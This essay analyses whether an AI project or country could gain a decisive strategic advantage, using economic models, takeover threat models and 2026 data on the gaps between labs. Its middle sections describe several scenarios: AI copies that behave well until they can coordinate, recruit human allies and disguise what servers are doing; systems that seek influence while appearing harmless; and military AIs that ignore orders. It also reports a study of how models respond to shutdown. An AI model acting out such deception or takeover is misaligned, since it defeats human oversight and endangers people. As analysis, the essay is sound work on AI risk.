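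Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The earlier ratios for Box 4 are based on this situation. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and 90% are public, it is as if a strong wind were supplying 90% of the leading car's acceleration and pushing the other car equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the 20th century.

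Some readers thought the original conclusion could still hold. One suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo granted that this might be a better model, but it would not restore his argument, because 300 secret ideas would then give only as much power as they did before the acceleration. Another reader pointed out that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely than in past periods of rapid change. But he was unsure whether slow leaks would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

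His revised view depended on how concentrated research was. If about 30% of all strategically relevant progress happened inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He noted that Christiano found it plausible for a major world power, but not a company, to pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation, perhaps already taken over by its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology, rather than going to war with the United States. By then he was thinking less about decisive advantages in general, and found a version of Christiano's own account of AI catastrophe the most plausible danger.

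His claim that a laboratory can keep secrets is doubtful. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated those companies and could take whatever it really wanted. This is second-hand, but if it is right, a laboratory's lead over a determined state could be much shorter than its lead over commercial rivals.

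### Two economies competing over AGI

Arguments about whether leads grow or shrink usually rely on intuition and historical analogy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, instead uses a mathematical model. In it, a leading and a following economy compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sytsma assumes can completely replace human labour. He tracks the gaps between the two economies in technology quality (Δx), how widely they use AI (Δz) and hardware (Δh), and sometimes also in capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the economies are level.

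When hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

Rate of change of Δx = λx Δx + β Δz

Rate of change of Δz = ρ Δx + λz Δz

A negative λx means imitation closes the technology gap. A positive λx means the leader's AI helps it build better AI faster than followers can copy it. λz is the equivalent for the gap in AI use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The gaps close only if λx + λz is below zero and λxλz is greater than βρ. A leader can therefore pull away even when λx and λz are both negative, if better AI and wider use reinforce each other strongly enough.

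A shortage of chips and data centres can stop the leader from pulling away. In one of Sytsma's examples, every gap would decay at 15% a year if left alone, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. With plentiful hardware, the gaps would widen because βρ (0.08) is greater than λxλz (0.0225). But when hardware is scarce, the leader can use its better AI only as fast as it can build capacity, and in this example the gaps slowly close. They would widen again if the leader reinvested enough of its extra income in hardware.

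Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two economies converged in 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the set-up. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the economies converged, but it made the divergence more extreme when they didn't.

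These percentages mostly reflect the ranges he chose. He drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs began with a self-reinforcing technology gap. The income gap reached 100-fold in 1,942 of those runs, or roughly 78%, but in only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, or about 5%. To justify the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress would survive imitation by the follower. The simulations show how much the outcome depends on this assumption, but they can't settle the disagreement with Hanson and Christiano, who would dispute it.

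The model also describes a much slower process than Bostrom's. Even with a self-reinforcing technology gap, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold income advantage, so governments would have far longer to respond than the six months in Bostrom's example. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower tried to hold the leader back once the income gap had reached five to one. Medium-strength measures against the leader's research, hardware and use of AI prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of those with it. He leaves out alliances and military action, and says that economic dominance alone would not amount to the power to coerce others.

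### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a route to a decisive strategic advantage that needs no attack. Exponential growth at equal rates would leave each country's share of world output unchanged, but after AGI, output could pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth might keep accelerating. If larger economies then grow faster in proportion to their size, output follows

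Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Take two blocs that start with 60% and 40% of world output and don't trade with each other. By the time the larger has covered 90% of the time to its theoretical infinity, it has about 86% of world output, and at 99% it has about 98%. Neither bloc has to start earlier or invent anything that the other lacks.

But countries that trade freely grow as one unit, so a country with a quarter of world output, such as the United States, could not outgrow a trading bloc made up of everyone else. The leader would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States above half, since Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from a quarter to about 73%. The United States and its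 allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive, but a leader whose economy doubled every few weeks could recover quickly.

Forethought finds the objection from copying the most convincing. American AI would be most profitable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. For example, AI systems built in the United States might direct German workers in German factories to make advanced robots, which would leave the robots and much of the practical knowledge in Germany. American companies would compete to make such deals. The government would have to give up short-term income and tightly control its own firms to stop them. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep the technology from spreading. The most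 likely scenario is probably that a group of allies extends today's export controls on AI chips.

Even a very large economic lead could be temporary, since followers catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. But a country could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

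A single company would find it much harder. Forethought imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires a trillion dollars' worth of factories and machines, and has nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. According to a later note, the faster case is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first. A company would find it easier than a country to avoid deals that help its rivals, but it would also have to keep its own government from intervening.

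### What each side needs to be true

Many projects could advance together even during fast growth, but only if copying speeds up roughly as much as invention. Suppose rivals now take a year to copy an advance, and research becomes 100 times faster. If copying also becomes 100 times faster, the delay falls to about four days, and the leader is still ahead by one year's progress at the old pace. If copying becomes only ten times faster, the delay is about five weeks, and the leader is ahead by ten years' progress at the old pace.

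How fast rivals can copy a new product depends largely on the AI they have. People reverse-engineer at human speed, so a leader with the only advanced AI would have little to fear from them. Rivals with slightly weaker AI could use it to copy faster. Christiano's claim that such AI will already be widely available therefore also supports the claim about diffusion, which becomes much less likely if he is wrong about availability.

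The case for a single leader requires much of the leader's progress to come from work others can't use. Fast growth alone is not enough, as Kokotajlo's mistake showed. The leader must also fund its research without selling away its advantage, and finish the project before anyone seizes or stops it. A state with allies could meet these conditions more easily than a company, since it can tax, restrict exports and defend itself. A company would need either a much faster takeoff or a government's support.

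## The view that no single system needs to be far ahead

If rivals copy one another quickly enough, no project gets far ahead and the third step of Bostrom's argument fails. Several writers think people could lose control of the world anyway. Some argue that they could lose it to a huge number of machines, each of which may be no cleverer than a capable person. Others describe a slow loss of human influence rather than a sudden takeover.

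### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined AI systems that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and supposed that they worked together to overthrow humanity, for reasons he left to later essays.

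Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just trained a human-level system has enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

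The computing used for training could keep one copy of the system working for 317 million years, or 317 million copies working for a year. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, and equal to between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy, and both figures are guesses. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training compute, there would be about 32 million copies. He chose assumptions that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and notes that using Cotra's central assumptions for both inputs would give more copies than his.

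Even 317 million copies would not put the AIs above the civilization baseline. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time workers, and the world has about five billion people of working age. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until they numbered in the billions. His argument still depends on rapid growth in numbers, though not on a gap in quality.

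Karnofsky thinks that before people tried to switch off the servers, the AI copies might persuade or pay human allies to rent property and computers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. The copies would mostly behave well until they could act together. He doubts that running only a few AIs would be safer, because that would leave unused computing power everywhere, and one system that broke into enough servers could multiply with little competition.

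The usual objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could overpower the others. Karnofsky replies that if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, only the totals on each side matter. This is true, but it follows from his assumption that AIs would side against people, including the AIs that Christiano expects people to use to defend themselves. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require one developer to be far ahead, but it does require the AIs of rival developers to join forces.

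### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is the best-known image of the argument from numbers.

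That essay was mainly about AI's benefits, but it also described limits on what such a country could do. Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, but he was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei asked what a national security adviser should think if a country of 50 million people suddenly appeared. Each inhabitant would be much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thought the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

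Quality still matters here, since each inhabitant would count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition on page 52. But none would surpass us as far as we surpass beetles, and one such genius would hardly threaten a state. Most of the country's strength comes from numbers and speed. Working without a break, 50 million minds at ten times human speed would do as many hours of work as about 2.2 billion full-time workers.

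Amodei has a better answer than Karnofsky to the objection about a balance of power. AI companies train their models in similar ways, and most systems may derive from very few base models, so the models may go wrong in similar ways. Some weapons also favour the attacker, so a few bad AIs might do great harm despite many good ones. The similarity between models explains why the defenders' AIs might fail at the same time as everyone else's, but not why the failed AIs would cooperate. A hundred models with the same flaw might each try to seize power for themselves.

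He also doubts part of the older case for AI takeover. In his experience, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text rather than pursuing one narrow goal. He thinks it is a mistake to treat a general argument about incentives as proof that they will seek power. He still finds it plausible that some model will become both coherent and destructive. But if the 50 million geniuses want different things, it is unclear what it would mean for the country to choose to take over.

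### Catastrophe without domination

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. An AI that destroyed both civilization and itself would not have achieved domination. As the EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner might also have to be safe from every later attack.

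Kaj Sotala, then writing for the Foundational Research Institute, introduced a lower threshold, which he called a major strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala 2018) defines this as any advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to create a catastrophic risk for humanity, where "catastrophic" means serious worldwide damage with ten million or more deaths. An AI might reach this threshold with one or two "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, and be mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences.

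A system does not need a lead over anybody to have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage. He observes that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. By his definition, several rival governments have had a major strategic advantage for decades.

Close competition could make an attack come sooner. Suppose two AIs could each gain a decisive advantage with enough preparation. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. In an invented example, an AI would have a 60% chance of success after a year's preparation, but only a 10% chance of getting that year before its rival attacks. Waiting gives it a 6% chance overall, so attacking now would be better even with only a 10% chance of success. Sotala calls one scenario of this kind "the wars of the desperate AIs".

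The lower threshold also supports a weaker conclusion. Ten million deaths would be among the worst disasters in history, but about 799 of every 800 people would survive, as would most governments. Sotala expects worse because the turmoil could weaken institutions and make the next failure harder to contain.

### Losing control by degrees

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects AI failure to unfold in two parts, more slowly than in the stereotype he rejects, where a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

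The first part concerns goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he should. Police forces that relied on such machines might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. People would notice and correct some of these problems, but eventually the corrections would be too complicated to make without AI. Meanwhile, most people would be getting richer, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

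The second part is more violent. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would be useful and seem harmless for as long as that served this goal. Society would eventually depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures, because the systems would have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. Military machines might ignore generals' orders, for example.

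One commenter warned that this future would still include robot armies, because by then any army that mattered would consist of machines. The AIs together must therefore be stronger than unaided humanity, although no AI needs to be far ahead of the others. Christiano grants that a fast enough takeoff would bring his expectations closer to the stereotype, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

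*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could be disempowered even if no AI seeks power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and workers spend what they earn on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies lose much of their reason to look after people. The paper compares such governments with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

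A remedy in one area may cause trouble in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then live on payments from a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and could end in extinction. This changes the fifth step of Bostrom's argument as well as the third. People as a whole could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

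In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that this account is too smooth. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms add up to a collapse, include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and the prospect of very powerful AI could set off mass resistance or conflict long before the AI exists.

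Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance, but they expect competitors who rely fully on AI to displace anyone who holds back. Christiano similarly expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. This reply is strong only when competition is close. A country could more safely keep slower human officials and judges with a ten-year lead over its rivals than with a six-week lead. Short leads between rival AI projects therefore make gradual disempowerment more likely but weaken Bostrom's argument, because its third step requires a long lead.

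### What survives of the original conclusion

The table compares these versions with three parts of Bostrom's conclusion.

| Version | Decisive advantage? | Takeover by one agent? | A single chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's copies | Yes, for the AIs as a group, if they coordinate | Only if the copies act as one | None after a successful takeover, but failed attempts might come first |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | Perhaps, for the country as a whole | Only if its inhabitants share an aim | As for Karnofsky |
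| Sotala's major advantage | No | No | No, unless the damage prevents recovery |
| *What failure looks like* | Eventually, for many systems together | No | Many chances early on, none after a large enough collapse |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Not needed | No | Many chances, each harder to take than the last |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Only the two arguments from numbers still allow for a takeover by one agent, and only if a vast number of copies counts as one agent.

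### Whether a million copies are one agent

Bostrom defines a copy clan as having one goal (pages 60 and 61), but running the same program a million times does not guarantee this. Copies of a program that aims to calculate the digits of pi all have the same goal, but if the program aims to keep itself running, each copy has a different goal, and two of them may compete for the last free server. Copies also receive different instructions and observe different things, so their goals might diverge even if they start out the same.

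*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, gives the example of an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. A court could count them by model, running instance or goal, and would get different answers. *The Pando Problem* argues more generally that much of AI safety borrows its idea of an individual from human beings. When people speak of an AI that schemes or protects its goals, they assume it is clear which thing is scheming. Pando is an aspen grove in Utah whose thousands of trunks grow from one root system, so it can be counted as one tree or thousands.

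Training can change whether a model counts an identical system as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five openly available models to give different answers to what "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues per answer. They then told each model about an identical system running elsewhere and asked whether it was the same self. Without this training, fewer than 1% of responses were yes. The figure was 70% for models trained to identify with their weights (the numbers that training sets), 80% for those trained to identify with their goal, 83% for their preferences, and zero for the one running process.

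The training also affected the models' choices. When an identical system was to take over their work, models that identified with their weights agreed to a shutdown in 74% of the responses that reached a decision, compared with 47% for untrained models. They were also more willing to be copied when the copy served no purpose (53% compared with 15%). A copy clan would behave in much the same way. Hao and Ho tested answers to written scenarios, which may be a poor guide to what models would do with real power. Still, their results suggest that a modest amount of training can make models regard one another as one self, which copying alone does not do.

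Copies may also cooperate without being one self. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish several possible reasons. The copies might want the same outcome, care about their group's success, or be good at predicting one another. To tell these apart, a researcher could give two copies opposed rewards. Copies that care about the group should keep cooperating, while those that cooperated only because their goals matched should stop. Perrault and Wilder discuss incidents in which OpenAI models helped one another during training even though this somewhat reduced their own chances of success, and conclude that the public evidence does not show why. In their own simulations, different models cooperated for different reasons, and changing the wording could dramatically alter a model's behaviour.

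Coordination itself seems to be easy. In the experiments in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that saw an entry left by another agent then read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 trials in one set-up and 280 of 286 in the other. Reading another agent's notes is a much more limited form of coordination than sharing a plan to overthrow someone.

Karnofsky could accept that the copies are many agents, because a coalition can win a war, but the coalition has to keep its secret. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of warning people, and they decide independently, there is about a 37% chance that none of them does. With 10,000 copies, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Copies of one model in similar situations would not decide independently, so the real chance that none warns people could be far higher. Their similarity could also help people,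 because if one copy is disposed to refuse, most of the others probably are too.

A victorious coalition would then have to divide the world. Bostrom's point about conspirators who later exclude one another would apply to it, and the survivors might face several hostile powers instead of a singleton. A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that a single agent could still emerge, because AIs may be able to merge their goals and so avoid the coordination problems of human organisations. A country that let all its AI-run companies merge would gain an advantage over the rest, and might end up with one AI in charge of its whole economy. That AI would need a large lead to go further, as in Bostrom's original argument.

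### More arguments or a replaced premise

Since 2014, much of the case for catastrophe has moved away from the idea that one system would be far ahead of everyone else. A charitable reading of this shift is that the danger has several independent causes, so doubts about one don't weaken the case for the others. Sotala calls such arguments disjunctive, because any one of several possible events would be bad enough by itself. A sceptic would say that a large gap between projects began to look doubtful, and that people who already believed the conclusion looked for new premises.

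The dates give the charitable reading some support. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) already listed people gradually handing over control as one of four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. Bostrom's own book has a chapter on a world with many competing powers, and Christiano said in 2019 that none of his concerns were new. The routes can also combine, since an AI that gained influence slowly might later leap ahead. But Hanson was disputing the large gap in 2008, so even early alternatives could have been a response to doubt.

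The newer arguments are also less independent than their number suggests. All but Sotala's, which sets a lower threshold, assume that AI will match people at most intellectual work, and all of them must explain why people fail to stop it in time. Their authors are not wholly independent either. The 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* discusses Karnofsky's work at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, though Karnofsky wrote his essay on copies in 2022.

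Dated forecasts would be better evidence if forecasters had given each route its own probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2014 put the chance of a takeover by one far-ahead system at 20% and the chance of an independent, gradual loss of control at 10%. The chance of at least one is 28%. If the forecaster now puts the first at 5%, the total should fall to 14.5%, unless they have learned something that makes the second more likely. If the total stayed at 28% without such news, that would suggest they had replaced a premise to keep their conclusion.

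It would also help if proponents said in advance what would count against the new versions. Karnofsky's version might be weakened if models from rival developers reliably reported one another's attempts to recruit them, even when they believed nobody was watching. Evidence against *Gradual Disempowerment* might be a country where AI has taken over most paid work but voters have as much power over their government as before.

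## Whether leads widen or close in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's version of the argument depends on a large gap between projects, though later versions may not. Researchers can now roughly measure that gap. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, a follower's lag is the time since the leading models first reached the follower's score.

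### Lags of a few months

Epoch AI found that, by this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The average is longer than the lags in three of Bostrom's six Cold War races and shorter than those in the other three. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said China had gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind, but Epoch's figures show no lag longer than 14 months since 2023.

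Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download) from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, caused excitement in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these counts may overstate its model's strength.

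Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. This is weak evidence against the idea that faster progress automatically shortens leads. In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a lead based on a fixed stock of secret ideas gets shorter as everyone speeds up. If progress did speed up over those months, the leaders' private advantages must have grown at least as fast. But the comparison covers less than a year and depends on when each developer released its models.

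The leading American companies are closer to one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points. Google and xAI were less than ten points behind it and OpenAI was 22 behind, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek trailed by 54 and 79. On an Elo scale, these ratings mean that voters should prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. Voters may not notice differences that matter in research, so small gaps on this scale don't rule out larger ones elsewhere.

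No company has held the lead for long. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leader since March 2023, or one every three or four months on average. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer, offers an explanation for a recent change. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, but from a slightly higher base, so it caught up and took the lead. If this is right, OpenAI's advantage lasted about a year before a rival matched it. A year's advantage would matter in a fast takeoff, but it made little difference at the pace of 2025.

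### Models that only their makers can use

All these comparisons use released models, and companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, identifies three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, on charts that Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November.

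If two rivals each keep their best model private for three months, the lag between their released models equals the lag between their internal ones. If only the leader does so, a public lag of seven months means a real lag of ten. Nobody outside the companies can tell which case is closer to the truth.

The companies can also use a model far more heavily than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who suggests they can use something like 10,000 times more computing power. So even a company that released every model immediately would keep an advantage in speed and in the number of copies it could run. A rival company with its own data centres would be at less of a disadvantage than an ordinary customer.

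### Why a score is not a ratio

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44. Claude's closest rival was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second. The ratio of two scores doesn't measure how much more capable one model is than another, so Claude's 48% lead over Muse Wonder doesn't mean it is 48% more capable. For example, a model that raises its score on a test from 96% to 98% gives only about 2% more correct answers but makes half as many mistakes. It may also have learned to solve problems that no earlier model could.

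Epoch's index has a different problem. Its zero point is arbitrary, so ratios between scores are not meaningful. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a ratio of 1.15. Subtracting 100 from every score would not change anything Epoch measured, but the ratio would become 50 to 30, or 1.67. Degrees Celsius also have an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

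Calculating a ratio requires a quantity that can sensibly double, such as the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length doubled every seven months on METR's older estimate, and about every three and a half months for more recent models. The table applies the formula for steady exponential growth to Epoch's shortest, average and longest lags for Chinese models. It also uses the 18-month doubling time from Box 4 and an invented one-month doubling time, which might apply if AI came to do most of the research.

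| Lag | Doubling every 18 months | Every 7 months | Every 3.5 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 14 months | 1.7 | 4 | 16 | 16,384 |

The average lag could therefore mean that the leader is 1.3 or 128 times ahead. Even the two doubling times from METR's own data give results that differ by a factor of two. Being able to do tasks four times as long also does not necessarily mean being four times as powerful, because a follower whose model can manage a day's work may be able to split a four-day project into pieces, although it still could not do work that is hard to split.

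### The same kind of discovery in two laboratories

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). This advance might have given either company a dangerous monopoly. Both told the American government. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers did not share them.

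Both companies were able to make such discoveries. Hanson and Christiano would expect this, since rivals with similar tools and talent should reach similar results. But the companies withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so the lag between them could be days or months. They also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had found different ones, each might still hold a secret it could use against the other.

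The two companies and the government did have knowledge that the rest of the world lacked, and they restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Those attacks affected no systems in use. Companies may well become more secretive as their discoveries become more useful to attackers, which would slow copying when a lead matters most.

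Still, the December secret will lose much of its value. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027. Others who move in time will be safe from these attacks even if they never learn what the weaknesses were. The companies also note that there are laboratories outside the United States, and rivals who know there are weaknesses to find have good reason to look for them.

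Private knowledge about how to build AI would do more to preserve a lead, because it can help produce the next advance. In 2026 METR investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic evidently thinks it has secrets its rivals could use. A company has an incentive to overrate its secrets, but METR saw much of the material and found it informative.

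### How close the crossover is

An AI passes Bostrom's crossover when it supplies more than half of the effort that improves it. In September 2026, Anthropic published a seemingly relevant estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

That figure describes who led the work, not how much it achieved. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised Claude. The figure also excludes what Anthropic gets from outside, such as better chips and published research, which Bostrom counts in the total. It can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the steps in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, and it may take longer than they would on some of its own work.

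METR tried to estimate AI's effect on progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

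These numbers allow a crude estimate of the distance to the crossover, where AI's share of the pace reaches 50%. If the previous pace was 1, with no contribution from AI, and the pace is now 2, AI has added 0.8 (80% of the increase), which is 40% of the total. AI's share is 23% if the pace is now 1.4, and 52% if it is 2.9. The calculation assumes that different kinds of effort simply add up and that the 80% applies to every estimate, neither of which METR established. It suggests that Anthropic was probably still short of the crossover in October 2026, although it was just past it on the most favourable reading of the benchmarks.

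nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of improvement also doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's later doubling might be the same one-time gain from reasoning models, arriving after a delay. METR's team had evidence that outsiders can't see, so its attribution deserves some weight, but nostalgebraist's explanation would also account for the public record. The two explanations imply different futures. AI assistance could keep growing as models improve, while a company can only introduce reasoning models once.

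Tom Davidson of Forethought divides the feedback into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026): a better model supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces a still better model. He thinks the evidence has greatly strengthened the first stage. The models' index scores rose by about two years of ordinary progress, but the research labour they could supply rose by much more than he would have expected. A modest difference in score can therefore hide a large difference in research ability, the quantity closest to what Bostrom's equation measures.

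Davidson changed his mind much less about the second stage. Researchers need computing power for experiments, but Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in its computing power. This counts against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows faster, but it doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of computing power will cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of particular bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely and that the question "could still go either way".

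### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss shows a steeper acceleration. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), although it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

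In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed results for METR from 13 models that OpenAI had tested on code from its own codebase. The models' log-perplexity, a standard way of stating the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token equally hard to guess. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. These figures do not mean that intelligence is growing seven times as fast.

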